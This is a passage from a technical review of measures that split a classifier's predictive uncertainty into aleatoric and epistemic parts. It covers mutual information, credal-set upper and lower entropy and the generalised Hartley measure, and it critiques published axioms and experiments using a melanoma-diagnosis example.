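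Another objection is that the measure assigns different epistemic uncertainties to beliefs of equal width. The intervals [0.3, 0.7] and [0.45, 0.85] are both 0.4 wide, so the learner seems equally well informed about p. Wimmer and colleagues report epistemic uncertainties of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Their second figure appears to be a mistake, because the formula gives 0.039 bits for the first interval and 0.043 for the second. These values still differ, so the objection is valid, but the difference is much smaller than the one reported.

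The effect is larger near the ends of the scale because the entropy curve is steep there. The interval [0.6, 1] has the same width and a mutual information of 0.068 bits. The contrast can be greater for small ensembles. Two networks that give melanoma probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 have a mutual information of 0.007 bits, while two that give 0 and 0.1 have 0.052 bits, about seven times as much.

Whether this difference in scores is a fault depends on how the score is used. A single melanoma diagnosis would rule out the network that gave melanoma a probability of 0, whereas no single label would do much to distinguish 0.45 from 0.55. A clinic choosing which lesion to biopsy to improve its training data should therefore prefer the lesion with the first pair of predictions. If the clinic wants to know how precisely it has estimated the probability of melanoma, the two pairs should score the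 same.

The variance of the networks' probabilities does give both pairs the same score. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared a variance-based measure with mutual information, using ensembles of five networks to detect images from unfamiliar data sets. Each measure's score was the probability that it gave a random unfamiliar image a higher value than a random familiar one. Across four pairs of data sets, the two scores differed by at most 0.013. For networks trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, mutual information scored 0.895 and variance 0.882. The sensitivity to location may be a flaw in principle, but it made little difference in this task.

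### Two axioms that conflict

Wimmer and colleagues set out their objections as violations of axioms. Two of these axioms concern how epistemic uncertainty should respond to a more spread-out belief:

- Epistemic uncertainty is greatest when the second-order distribution is uniform.
- Epistemic uncertainty rises, or at least doesn't fall, under a mean-preserving spread.

A mean-preserving spread adds random noise to each possible value of p without changing its average. For example, we can spread a belief that p is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 into one that p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. We move three eighths of the weight on 0.4 to 0.9 and the rest to 0.1, which keeps the average at 0.4. Similarly, we move three eighths of the weight on 0.6 to 0.1 and the rest to 0.9. The overall mean stays at 0.5, while mutual information rises from 0.029 to 0.531 bits.

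Their Proposition 4, that mutual information violates the second axiom, is wrong. A mean-preserving spread leaves the average prediction unchanged, so total entropy stays the same. Entropy is concave, meaning that the entropy of an average is at least as high as the average of the entropies, so the spread can only lower the average entropy or leave it unchanged. Mutual information is total entropy minus average entropy, so it cannot fall.

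The example that accompanies the proposition doesn't show a violation either. It replaces an even split between p = 0.45 and p = 0.95 with the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. This is not a mean-preserving spread, because the mean changes from 0.70 to 0.50, and mutual information rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits, which is the direction the axiom requires.

Sale and colleagues, including Wimmer, later proved that mutual information strictly increases under any nontrivial mean-preserving spread. They don't mention that this reverses the earlier proposition. They repeat only the objection about location, which is sound.

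The list of axioms has a deeper problem. If each value p drawn from the uniform distribution is replaced by 1 with probability p and by 0 otherwise, the result is an even split between 0 and 1. The replacement for each p averages p, so the split is a mean-preserving spread of the uniform distribution. Any measure that strictly increases under such spreads must be higher for the split, so the uniform distribution cannot have the highest score. Under the weak version of the axiom, it could at best tie with the split.

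No measure can satisfy both axioms in their strict form, so it is unfair to fault mutual information for failing to do so. Mutual information satisfies the second axiom, which someone who thinks of epistemic uncertainty as dispersion or disagreement will want to keep. Someone who thinks of it as ignorance will want to keep the first instead.

Sale and colleagues list both axioms as desirable, though they call the first controversial. They also require that a mixture of certainties, such as the even split between 0 and 1, have no aleatoric uncertainty. This is plausible, since each hypothesis predicts the outcome with certainty. But if the components must add up to the total, all of the split's 1 bit of uncertainty must be epistemic, a result Wimmer and colleagues found inappropriate.

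*An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2025) drops the axiom about the uniform distribution, because regression predicts a number instead of a class and no uniform distribution covers an unbounded range. It instead requires epistemic uncertainty to be greatest when the variance is infinite. Mutual information fails this requirement too, and it still changes when a belief shifts without changing width. Regression also has a problem that classification doesn't, because the entropy of a continuous outcome can be negative, and so can the values for aleatoric and total uncertainty.

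### Experiments with ten-member ensembles

Wimmer and colleagues also tested whether the components behave sensibly in practice. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, each with ten classes. Some of their classifiers were deep ensembles of ten neural networks. For the others, they used a Laplace approximation: they trained a single network, fitted a normal distribution around its parameters and drew ten sets of parameters from it. They repeated each experiment three times.

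In the first experiment, they trained on shares of the data ranging from 1% to 100%. They expected epistemic uncertainty to start high and fall, and aleatoric uncertainty to rise towards a constant value. The table gives the averages over the test images, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible entropy for ten classes.

| Classifier | Aleatoric, 1% of data | Aleatoric, all data | Epistemic, 1% of data | Epistemic, all data |
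|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 0.710 | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.071 |
| Laplace, CIFAR-10 | 0.636 | 0.046 | 0.214 | 0.028 |
| Deep ensemble, MNIST | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| Laplace, MNIST | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.766 | 0.072 |

Aleatoric uncertainty fell steeply in three of the four cases as the training set grew. The CIFAR-10 photographs did not become less ambiguous, so most of the deep ensemble's initial estimate of aleatoric uncertainty on them was due to a lack of data. Only the Laplace approximation on MNIST came close to the expected pattern.

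A likely explanation is that networks trained on very few photographs all spread their probabilities widely and in similar ways, so their predictions hardly differ. The formula then counts uncertainty caused by the lack of data as aleatoric. The results for 2% of the data fit this explanation. Aleatoric uncertainty in the CIFAR-10 ensemble had already dropped to 0.443, while epistemic uncertainty had risen to 0.332. The networks may need to learn something from the data before their predictions can differ much.

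The second experiment reduced the resolution of the images. At 10% of the original, an MNIST digit is three pixels by three. The deep ensemble's aleatoric uncertainty rose from 0.005 to 0.529, as it should have, while its epistemic uncertainty rose only from 0.003 to 0.012. Wimmer and colleagues had expected a clearer increase in epistemic uncertainty, because the boundaries between classes become more complicated. That expectation seems debatable, because a nine-pixel image leaves much less to learn than a full-size one. Tens of thousands of examples may be enough to learn how often each digit produces a given pattern, in which case epistemic uncertainty should be low.

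The Laplace approximation split the uncertainty on the same blurred digits very differently, into 0.386 aleatoric and 0.313 epistemic. At 5% resolution, its epistemic uncertainty rose further to 0.474, while the aleatoric part fell slightly. The two methods therefore give incompatible estimates of how much additional data would help.

The deep ensemble and the Laplace approximation also disagreed in the third experiment, where the classifiers learned to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then classified shapes that were closer and closer to squares. This is a clear case of ambiguity between two known classes. Most of the increase in uncertainty was aleatoric for the deep ensemble but epistemic for the Laplace approximation. When the test images were irregular polygons, which belong to neither class, both parts rose for the deep ensemble, but almost only the epistemic part rose for the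 Laplace approximation. The Laplace approximation's total was about five times as high as the ensemble's.

In smaller tests on artificial data with four classes, the design of the ensemble strongly affected its uncertainty estimates. Making the trees in a random forest deeper lowered its aleatoric uncertainty considerably but hardly changed its accuracy. Even when three quarters of the labels were random, the forest's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was only moderate.

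The estimate of epistemic uncertainty also depends on the number of networks. With 1% of the MNIST data, the Laplace approximation had an average epistemic uncertainty of 0.583 for five sampled networks and 0.766 for ten, while the aleatoric part stayed at 0.009. Wimmer and colleagues describe their results as fairly robust to ensemble size, apart from a few extreme settings such as this one. But in the results they report for different amounts of training data, ten networks always gave more epistemic uncertainty than five.

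These experiments show that the split is often misleading in practice, but not that the formula is the cause. Both methods used the same formula, and the results depended heavily on which method supplied the predictions. If an ensemble's predictions represent epistemic uncertainty badly, no measure computed from them can recover the missing information.

Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification*, studied a classifier that learns whether two examples belong to the same class. To label a new case, it compares the case with every training example and combines the answers, which can serve as the members of an ensemble. On 99 small data sets, the correlation between its aleatoric and total uncertainty was 0.98. Belaid and colleagues infer that aleatoric uncertainty dominates the total. With so few training examples,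 however, epistemic uncertainty is likely to be considerable too, and the aleatoric figure may include some of it, as it did on CIFAR-10.

They also created an artificial data set with a noisy region in the centre and a nearly empty region elsewhere. An ordinary random forest assigned too much aleatoric uncertainty to the empty region. Their own classifier, built on the same kind of forest, corrected this by forming the ensemble differently. It assigned the highest aleatoric uncertainty to the noisy centre and the highest epistemic uncertainty to the empty region.

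### Mutual information as expected information gain

Defenders of mutual information can accept most of the numbers in these objections and still reject the conclusion. Wimmer and colleagues themselves call the values mathematically correct and meaningful. An even split between p = 0 and p = 1 scores 1 bit because a single label reveals which value is correct, while the uniform belief scores 0.28 bits because a single label gives fairly little information about p.

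The 0.28 bits are also the amount by which total entropy is expected to fall in the long run, as the clinic sees more biopsies. Suppose every lesion of a certain type is either a melanoma or a mole, and the clinic starts with a uniform belief about the proportion of melanomas. Its total uncertainty about the next lesion is then 1 bit. If the first biopsy shows a melanoma, the probability that the next lesion is also a melanoma rises to 2/3, and total entropy falls to 0.918 bits, of which 0.721 are aleatoric and 0.197 epistemic. The three entropy figures are the same if the first biopsy shows a mole.

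After thousands of biopsies, the clinic will know the proportion almost exactly, and only the randomness will be left. The remaining entropy could be anywhere between 0 and 1 bit, but it averages 0.72 bits under the uniform belief because most proportions leave a good deal of randomness. The expected long-run reduction is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. If epistemic uncertainty means the part that more data can be expected to remove, it is 0.28 bits here, even for a learner who starts with no data.

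The argument assumes that the uniform distribution is a genuine forecast. Wimmer and colleagues would reply that the distribution represents ignorance and does not justify averaging over the possible proportions. The dispute therefore returns to whether any distribution can represent complete ignorance, which no choice of formula can settle.

If a learner's beliefs are a sound forecast, its conditional entropy should stay the same on average as data arrive, just as it stayed at 0.72 bits after the first biopsy. Individual data sets may raise or lower it, but any predictable change would already be reflected in the learner's beliefs. The steep and repeated falls on CIFAR-10 therefore suggest that the ensembles' beliefs at 1% of the data were poor forecasts.

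In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues read the experiments in much the same way. They treat mutual information as an estimate of how far the entropy of the prediction will eventually fall, and stress that this estimate can be very inaccurate when data are scarce. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data had an epistemic uncertainty of 0.23, but its total uncertainty fell by 0.82, from 0.94 to 0.12, once it had all the data. Assuming that all of the initial 0.94 was removable would have been more accurate. On MNIST, the Laplace approximation slightly overestimated the fall, giving 0.77 when the actual fall was 0.68. Bickford Smith and colleagues caution that such experiments don't meet all the assumptions under which mutual information is a proper estimate of the long-run reduction.

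Mutual information works well in active learning despite being a poor estimate of the long-run reduction. In their experiments, choosing examples by mutual information led to better accuracy than choosing them by total entropy, which estimated the long-run reduction better. Their explanation is that active learning looks only a step or so ahead, so the relevant quantity is how much the next label will reveal about the model, and mutual information estimates that more directly.

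They tested this on very simple models for which they could calculate every quantity exactly, with 1 to 1,000 observations and 50 random repetitions. Mutual information was closer to the true expected information from the next observation than to the eventual fall in entropy, though they don't claim that this holds in general. Both errors shrank as data accumulated, because the model became better at simulating what it would see next.

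However, information about a model's parameters is not always useful. Many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same predictions, and a label may distinguish between settings that give the same predictions for the cases the clinic cares about. Bickford Smith and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which choosing labels for their expected effect on predictions worked better than choosing them for their effect on parameters.

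### The measure depends on the question

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision rather than a measure, and define uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the best available action. If the action is to state a probability for every class and the loss is the negative log of the probability stated for the true label, the best action is to state one's actual beliefs, and the expected loss is the entropy of those beliefs. A different loss leads to a different measure, and alternatives based on proper scoring rules extend this idea.

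The removable part of uncertainty then depends on the loss, the learning method, and how new data will be collected. A clinic can expect a different reduction from labeling another thousand photographs from its own patients than from collecting photographs from other countries. Conditional entropy and mutual information do not account for how new data will be collected. They implicitly assume an exact Bayesian update on labels that the model itself simulates.

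*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) defines total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the model that makes the prediction and the true model. This is the average surprise of labels drawn from the predicting model, with surprise measured by the true model's probabilities. It equals the predicting model's entropy, which serves as aleatoric uncertainty, plus that model's divergence from the true one, which serves as epistemic uncertainty.

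The true model is unknown, so Schweighofer and colleagues consider three substitutes for it: one particular model, the average prediction, or a model drawn at random from the posterior. The prediction can come from the same three sources, which gives nine measures. The table gives five of them for networks A, B and C. When the prediction and the substitute both come from randomly drawn networks, the two draws are independent, so the same network may be drawn twice.

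| Source of the prediction | Stand-in for the truth | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average | The average | 1.4855 | 0 | 1.4855 |
| A random network | The average | 1.3629 | 0.1226 | 1.4855 |
| The average | A random network | 1.4855 | 0.1256 | 1.6111 |
| A random network | A random network | 1.3629 | 0.2482 | 1.6111 |
| Network A | The average | 1.1568 | 0.1228 | 1.2796 |

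The standard split, in the second row, describes a clinic that picks a network at random for each photograph and treats the average as the truth. Most clinics would instead predict with the average. The first row covers that case and gives no epistemic uncertainty, because the prediction and the stand-in for the truth are identical. The third row keeps the average as the prediction but allows any of the three networks to be right, which seems closer to the clinic's actual position.

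Schweighofer and colleagues also change the meaning of aleatoric uncertainty, treating it as a property of the model that makes the prediction rather than of the lesion. For the same photograph, it is 1.1568 bits for a clinic that relies on network A and 1.4855 bits for one that relies on the networks' average prediction. Schweighofer and colleagues still regard the average of the networks' entropies as the best available estimate of the randomness under the true model, but they agree with Wimmer and colleagues that it is not a bound.

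Using the average as a stand-in for the truth also has a weakness, because the average may be a distribution that no plausible model would produce. If one network gives a mole probability 1 and another gives a melanoma probability 1, their average is an even split, which contradicts both predictions. But replacing the average with a random network makes the epistemic and total uncertainty infinite in the same example. Whenever the two draws differ, one network gives probability 0 to the label that the other gives probability 1, so the surprise is infinite. Of the three stand-ins, only the average guarantees finite values.

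Schweighofer and colleagues tested the measures on detecting errors, deciding when to abstain and recognising unfamiliar inputs. No measure was best in every case, and the ranking depended on the task and on how they sampled the models.

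## Upper and lower entropy of a set of distributions

A credal set gives its members no weights, so it has no average entropy. It does have a largest and a smallest one. For a credal set Q, upper entropy and lower entropy are

S^*(Q) = max S(p) and S_*(Q) = min S(p), over all p in Q.

S^* is usually interpreted as total uncertainty, S_* as aleatoric uncertainty, and S^* − S_* as epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and colleagues trace upper entropy to 2003 work by Abellan and Moral, and this decomposition to a 2006 paper.

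In the triangle formed by networks A, B and C, network A has the lowest entropy, S_* = 1.157 bits, and a mixture of B and C has the highest, S^* = 1.584 bits. The difference is 0.428 bits, about three and a half times the mutual information of the same three networks, 0.123 bits. The difference is never smaller than the mutual information, because the average prediction lies in the set, so its entropy cannot exceed S^*, and the average of the networks' entropies cannot be lower than S_*.

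### Two classes

With two classes, a credal set is an interval [a, b] for the probability of the positive class. Let h(p) be the entropy of (p, 1 − p), which peaks at p = 1/2 and falls away on both sides. The maximum is then at the point of the interval closest to 1/2, and the minimum is at one of the ends:

- S^* = 1 if the interval contains 1/2, and otherwise the larger of h(a) and h(b).
- S_* = the smaller of h(a) and h(b).

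| Interval | S^* (total) | S_* (aleatoric) | Difference (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 0.5] | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| [0.4, 0.6] | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| [0.2, 0.6] | 1 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| [0, 0.2] | 0.722 | 0 | 0.722 |
| [0, 0.5] | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| [0, 1] | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Most of the arguments about these measures concern rows of this table.

### Three or more classes

The lower entropy of an ensemble is easy to compute. Entropy is concave, so a mixture's entropy is at least the smallest entropy among its components. The minimum over the set is therefore reached at a corner, which is one network's predicted distribution, so it is enough to compute each network's entropy and take the smallest.

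The maximum can lie anywhere in the set, and finding it takes a numerical solver. On 59 data sets with at most ten classes, González-García and colleagues needed 9.3 seconds on average to compute upper entropy for a whole test set, and about 0.001 seconds for lower entropy. Taking the highest entropy among the networks avoids the solver but gives only a lower bound on S^*, as *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) shows. The bound is poor when two networks are certain of different labels, since each has an entropy of 0 but their even mixture has an entropy of 1 bit.

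Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, add an upper bound that also needs only the networks' entropies. Suppose we pick one of M networks at random, using the weights of a mixture, and then draw a label from it. The pick has an entropy of at most log2 M, and the label adds, on average, at most the highest entropy of any network. The label alone cannot be more uncertain than the pick and the label together, so S^* is at most the highest network entropy plus log2 M. With 1,000 classes and three networks whose highest entropy is 2 bits, S^* lies between 2 and 3.58 bits, well below the maximum of 9.97. With two classes and at least two networks, the bound is always at least 1 bit, which is the maximum entropy for two classes, so Caprio and colleagues use the exact formula in that case.

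When the bounds are too loose, the solver adjusts the weights of the mixture step by step. Caprio and colleagues give a rule for when it can stop, which the lesion example illustrates:

1. The solver starts from equal weights, which give the average prediction (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with an entropy of 1.486 bits.
2. It works out the clinic's average surprise at labels drawn from each network, if the clinic predicts with this mixture. The values are 1.280 bits for A, 1.427 for B and 1.750 for C.
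3. The largest of these exceeds the entropy by 0.264 bits. Because entropy is concave, S^* cannot be more than 0.264 bits above the current value.
4. The solver moves weight towards C and repeats the calculation.

The mixture puts a weight of 0.215 on B, 0.785 on C and none on A. The average surprise is then 1.584 bits for B and C and 1.566 bits for A. None of these values exceeds the mixture's entropy of 1.584 bits, so the solver has found the maximum.

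Some classifiers produce bounds on each class probability instead of one distribution from each of several networks. *CreINNs* (Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues, 2024) trains neural networks whose weights are intervals, so every class receives a lower and an upper probability. It computes both S^* and S_* by optimising over all the distributions within these bounds. The minimum can be harder to find than the maximum, because the corners of the set aren't known in advance and a simple search may stop at the wrong one. For instance, if the probability of one of two classes lies in [0.2, 0.7], a search that starts at 0.6 and always moves towards lower entropy ends at 0.7, where the entropy is 0.881 bits. The minimum is 0.722 bits, at 0.2.

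### Upper entropy as the total

The stopping rule also gives the upper entropy S^* a practical meaning, as the lowest limit on average surprise that the clinic can guarantee if it trusts its credal set but nothing more specific. If the clinic predicts with the highest-entropy mixture, its average surprise is at most 1.584 bits, whichever distribution in the triangle is right. No other prediction can guarantee less, because the mixture itself might be right, and no prediction can then have an average surprise below the mixture's entropy.

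Its formal support comes from six axioms for measures on credal sets, which Hüllermeier and colleagues take from earlier work:

- The measure is never negative and has an upper limit, for example log2 K, which complete ignorance reaches.
- It changes continuously with the set.
- It does not fall when the set grows.
- For a single distribution, it equals Shannon entropy.
- The uncertainty about two questions together is at most the sum of their separate uncertainties.
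- If the two questions are independent, it equals that sum.

Upper entropy satisfies all six properties. The third holds because adding distributions to a set cannot lower its maximum entropy. The fifth holds because the entropy of the highest-entropy joint distribution is at most the sum of the entropies of its two marginals. Each marginal belongs to the corresponding marginal credal set, so its entropy is at most the upper entropy of that set.

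However, the axioms also admit total measures other than S^*. Bronevich and Rozenberg report that on belief functions, which can represent every two-class credal set, the sum of two admissible total measures is also admissible. One such sum adds upper entropy to the generalised Hartley measure, which for two classes equals the width of the probability interval.

The choice matters because S^* has an obvious defect. It reaches its maximum once the set contains the uniform distribution and stays there however much the set grows. With two classes, known equal chances and complete ignorance, which give one class the probability intervals [0.5, 0.5] and [0, 1], both have an upper entropy of 1 bit, as does every other interval that contains 1/2. These are exactly the cases in which the evidence does not settle which label is more probable, and upper entropy cannot rank them.

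Abellan and Moral observe that a measure of uncertainty must be able to exceed log K if it is to be higher for ignorance than for a uniform distribution. The sum of upper entropy and the generalised Hartley measure can. With two classes, log K is 1 bit, and the sum is 1 bit when the probability of one class lies in [0.5, 0.5], 1.2 bits for [0.4, 0.6] and 2 bits for [0, 1].

Whether the defect matters depends on what the total is for. Hüllermeier and colleagues concede that ranking ignorance above a known fair coin makes sense for describing knowledge but less so for prediction, where the uniform distribution is already about the worst case. As with the total for an ensemble, the defect affects only a clinic that can wait for more data.

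Caprio and colleagues' classifier uses the other two numbers to recover some of the lost information. It abstains when S^* comes within a chosen margin of log2 K, and gives the reason as randomness if S_* is at least half of S^*, and as ignorance otherwise. It would abstain on both of these intervals but give different reasons. With a margin of 0.1 bits, it would also abstain on the lesion with the three networks. Network C's entropy of 1.571 bits is already above the threshold of 1.485, so no solver is needed. The reason given would be randomness, because S_* is 1.157, more than half of S^*.

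### Lower entropy as a guaranteed minimum

The lower entropy S_* can fall when the set grows. If the interval [0.4, 0.6] widens to [0.2, 0.6], S_* drops from 0.971 to 0.722 bits, and for complete ignorance it is 0. This looks wrong for a measure of randomness, because the lesions do not become more predictable when the clinic knows less about them.

Hüllermeier and colleagues reply that S_* is a lower bound on the randomness, and that a bound should behave this way. If the true distribution is in the set, at least S_* bits of uncertainty will remain however much the clinic learns. A larger set gives a weaker guarantee. Under complete ignorance, a value of 0 means that no randomness is guaranteed, not that the label is predictable. They suggest the name "guaranteed aleatoric uncertainty" and agree with George Klir, who applied the axioms only to total uncertainty.

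Interpreted as a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty, S_* avoids the objection that conditional entropy gives a precise figure even for a learner who knows nothing about p. The credal set [0, 1] implies only that the randomness is between 0 and 1 bit. Hüllermeier and colleagues therefore consider reporting aleatoric uncertainty as the interval from S_* to S^*. Upper entropy would then be both the measure of total uncertainty and the upper bound on the aleatoric part.

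The guarantee is only as good as the credal set, and with an ensemble, a single network determines the lower entropy S_*. Suppose nine networks give melanoma a probability of 0.5 and a tenth gives it 0.99. Conditional entropy is 0.91 bits, but lower entropy is 0.08 bits, the entropy of the tenth network's prediction. If that network is merely overconfident, S_* is still a valid bound but a nearly useless one, and the other 0.92 bits count as epistemic. It is worse if all the networks spread their probabilities too widely, as the CIFAR-10 networks trained on 1% of the data probably did, because the true distribution may then lie outside the set and its entropy may be below S_*.

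### The difference depends on where the set lies

The intervals [0.4, 0.6] and [0, 0.2] for the probability of one of two labels are both 0.2 wide. The difference between upper and lower entropy is 0.029 bits for the first and 0.722 bits for the second, about 25 times as much. Yet only the first interval leaves open which label is more probable. Hüllermeier and colleagues find this counterintuitive and would expect the first interval to have the larger difference.

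The cause is again the steepness of the entropy curve near 0 and 1. For a narrow interval away from 1/2, the difference between upper and lower entropy is roughly the interval's width times the slope of the curve there. Mutual information also depends on location, but often much less. It was nearly the same for beliefs spread uniformly over [0.3, 0.7] and [0.45, 0.85], whereas the entropy differences for these intervals are 0.119 and 0.390 bits.

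The difference between the upper and lower entropy measures uncertainty about the aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and colleagues interpret it as the range of values the randomness could take, so the objection by González-García and colleagues that it is a mere residual with no clear meaning of its own seems too strong. Every probability in [0.4, 0.6] makes the outcome almost as random as a fair coin, so a clinic with this interval knows the amount of randomness very well, even though it doesn't know which label is more probable. With [0, 0.2], the outcome might be certain or fairly random. The difference is a coherent quantity, but it is rarely what people mean by "epistemic uncertainty". Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues use it for problems with many classes, but for two classes they switch to measures they consider more rational.

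The supplement to the paper by Hüllermeier and colleagues shows the effect on a learner that watches a biased coin. The problem is less of a toy than it sounds, because a decision tree does much the same when it estimates the share of melanomas among the lesions that end up in one of its leaves. The learner uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which turns a heads out of n tosses into the interval

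[a/(n + s), (a + s)/(n + s)].

The model in effect adds s imaginary tosses with unknown results. The lower end of the interval is the proportion of heads if they all land tails, and the upper end is the proportion if they all land heads. Hüllermeier and colleagues set s = 2, a common recommendation. The interval's width is then 2/(n + 2), which depends on the number of tosses but not on how they fall. Before the first toss, the interval is [0, 1].

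The table gives the results for three coins when the share of heads in ten tosses equals the coin's bias. The last column gives the difference after 100 tosses with the same share of heads.

| Chance of heads | Interval after 10 tosses | S^* | S_* | Difference | Difference after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | [0.417, 0.583] | 1 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.0003 |
| 0.7 | [0.583, 0.750] | 0.980 | 0.811 | 0.169 | 0.023 |
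| 0.9 | [0.750, 0.917] | 0.811 | 0.414 | 0.397 | 0.060 |

After ten tosses, all three intervals are equally wide, but the difference between upper and lower entropy is about 20 times as large for the coin with a bias of 0.9 as for the fair coin. Hüllermeier and colleagues plot the expected values as the tosses accumulate and find the same order overall. For each coin, upper entropy falls and lower entropy rises towards the true entropy, as they should, so the difference is misleading only when used to compare coins.

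The comparison can badly mislead a learner. After 100 tosses, the coin with a bias of 0.9 still has a higher score than the fair coin after ten, although its interval is more than eight times narrower. A clinic that chose its next biopsies by this score would keep sampling a type of lesion it already understands and neglect one for which it does not yet know the more common diagnosis. The ranking also conflicts with ordinary statistics, since for the same number of tosses the observed share of heads is a more accurate estimate for a coin with a bias of 0.9 than for a fair one.

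### Whether the difference grows with the set

A measure of ignorance should not fall when the set of possible distributions grows. The entropy difference S^* − S_* meets this requirement, because enlarging the set cannot lower S^* or raise S_*. Bronevich and Rozenberg correctly list the requirement as satisfied, while *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) states that the difference fails it.

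The claim by Chau and colleagues also fails for their own version of the axiom, which compares lower probabilities instead of sets. Under this version, if one model's lower probability for every event is no higher than another's, it must have at least as much epistemic uncertainty. The two versions agree if a credal set always contains every distribution that its lower probabilities allow, but the set of mixtures of an ensemble may not. The triangle of networks A, B and C has the same lower probabilities as the larger set of all distributions within the networks' ranges, so the two should have the same score under the axiom. However, the larger set contains the uniform distribution and the triangle just misses it, so their differences are 0.4282 and 0.4277 bits, which violates the axiom.

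A stricter requirement, that the difference must rise whenever the set grows, fails for plain sets. The difference is 1 bit for both the interval [0, 0.5] and the interval [0, 1], so it does not fall when a clinic learns that at most half of such lesions are melanomas. Bronevich and Rozenberg confirm the weaker property that the difference is zero only when the set contains a single distribution.

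One of the six axioms requires the measure to equal Shannon entropy for a single distribution. This axiom has to change for a purely epistemic measure, and *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?* (2023) replaces it because it brings in aleatoric uncertainty. In the version Chau and colleagues use, the measure must be zero for a single distribution. The entropy difference meets this condition because S^* and S_* are then equal.

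The difference between upper and lower entropy is not subadditive, but this failure seems harmless. Suppose two photographs each show a melanoma with a known probability of one half, and the clinic knows only that the two diagnoses always match, always differ, or follow some mixture of these patterns. Each photograph on its own has no epistemic uncertainty, so subadditivity would require the pair to have none either. But the pair has an upper entropy of 2 bits and a lower entropy of 1, and the difference of 1 bit reflects the clinic's ignorance of how the diagnoses are related. Bronevich and Rozenberg use this credal set to show that no subadditive measure can detect every kind of ignorance, and they regard subadditivity as the less important property.

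They also show that the difference can rise when classes are merged, which is harder to defend. Suppose the clinic knows that a lesion is a keratosis with probability 0.5 and otherwise a mole or a melanoma, in unknown proportions. Upper entropy is 1.5 bits, at (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and lower entropy is 1 bit, so the difference is 0.5 bits. If the clinic now asks only whether the lesion is a mole, keratosis and melanoma merge into one class, and the probability of a mole lies in [0, 0.5]. The total falls to 1 bit, as it should for a less detailed question, but the epistemic part rises from 0.5 to 1 bit even though the clinic knows as much as before.

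## The generalised Hartley measure

The difference between upper and lower entropy measures how much the randomness could vary within a credal set, so it can be small for a wide set and large for a narrow one. The generalised Hartley measure, GH, responds to the size of the set instead. It converts the set's lower probabilities into weights on sets of labels, then uses the weights to add up the Hartley measures of those sets:

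GH(Q) = Σ m(A) log2 |A|, over all non-empty sets A of labels.

The weight m(A) is the Möbius mass of A.

The formula predates its use in machine learning. In *Uncertainty Measures in Evidence Theory*, Pellegrini and Brunelli (2026) trace it to a measure by Higashi and Klir for possibility theory, which grades outcomes by how possible they are. Dubois and Prade then extended it to belief functions. In *A Non-specificity Measure for Convex Sets of Probability Distributions*, Abellán and Moral (1999) extended it to credal sets in general. Hüllermeier and Waegeman presented it to machine-learning researchers as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, with upper entropy as the total and S^* − GH as the aleatoric part.

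### From lower probabilities to masses

The mass of a single label is its lower probability. The mass of a larger set is its lower probability minus the masses of all the smaller sets inside it. For the triangle formed by networks A, B and C, "mole or melanoma" has a lower probability of 0.6. Subtracting the masses of mole (0.3) and melanoma (0.2) leaves a mass of 0.1 for the pair. The table applies the same rule to every set.

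| Set of labels | Lower probability | Mass | Hartley measure | Mass × Hartley measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Melanoma | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Keratosis | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mole, melanoma | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Mole, keratosis | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Melanoma, keratosis | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 0.1 | 1.585 | 0.158 |

The masses add up to 1, and the last column adds up to GH = 0.458 bits.

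We can picture the masses as 100 lesions, sorted by how much the clinic knows about each. Thirty are moles, 20 are melanomas and 10 are keratoses. Another 10 are either moles or melanomas, 20 are either moles or keratoses, and 10 could be any of the three. GH is the average number of bits needed to settle a lesion's diagnosis, given its group. The 60 lesions with a definite diagnosis add nothing to GH, however evenly they are split among the three labels, because that split reflects randomness, not ignorance.

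### Two cases with a simple formula

With two classes, the credal set is an interval [a, b] for the probability of the positive class. The lower probabilities of the two labels are a and 1 − b, which leaves a mass of b − a for the pair. The Hartley measure of a pair is 1 bit, so

GH = b − a.

The intervals [0.4, 0.6] and [0, 0.2] both have a GH of 0.2 bits, but their entropy differences are 0.029 and 0.722 bits. GH also distinguishes [0, 0.5] from [0, 1], which have the same entropy difference. For two classes, GH equals the width of the interval, so *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) is wrong to describe the width as an improvement on GH.

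The other simple case mixes a known distribution with complete ignorance. Suppose the clinic knows the frequencies of the K diagnoses for most of its lesions, but a fault has erased the records of a share ε, which could contain anything. Chau and colleagues give the lower probabilities for this kind of credal set. For every set of labels except the full one, the lower probability is 1 − ε times the known probability, because the erased records might all fall outside the set. The single labels therefore carry a total mass of 1 − ε, the full set carries the remaining ε, and the sets in between carry nothing. The result is

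GH = ε log2 K.

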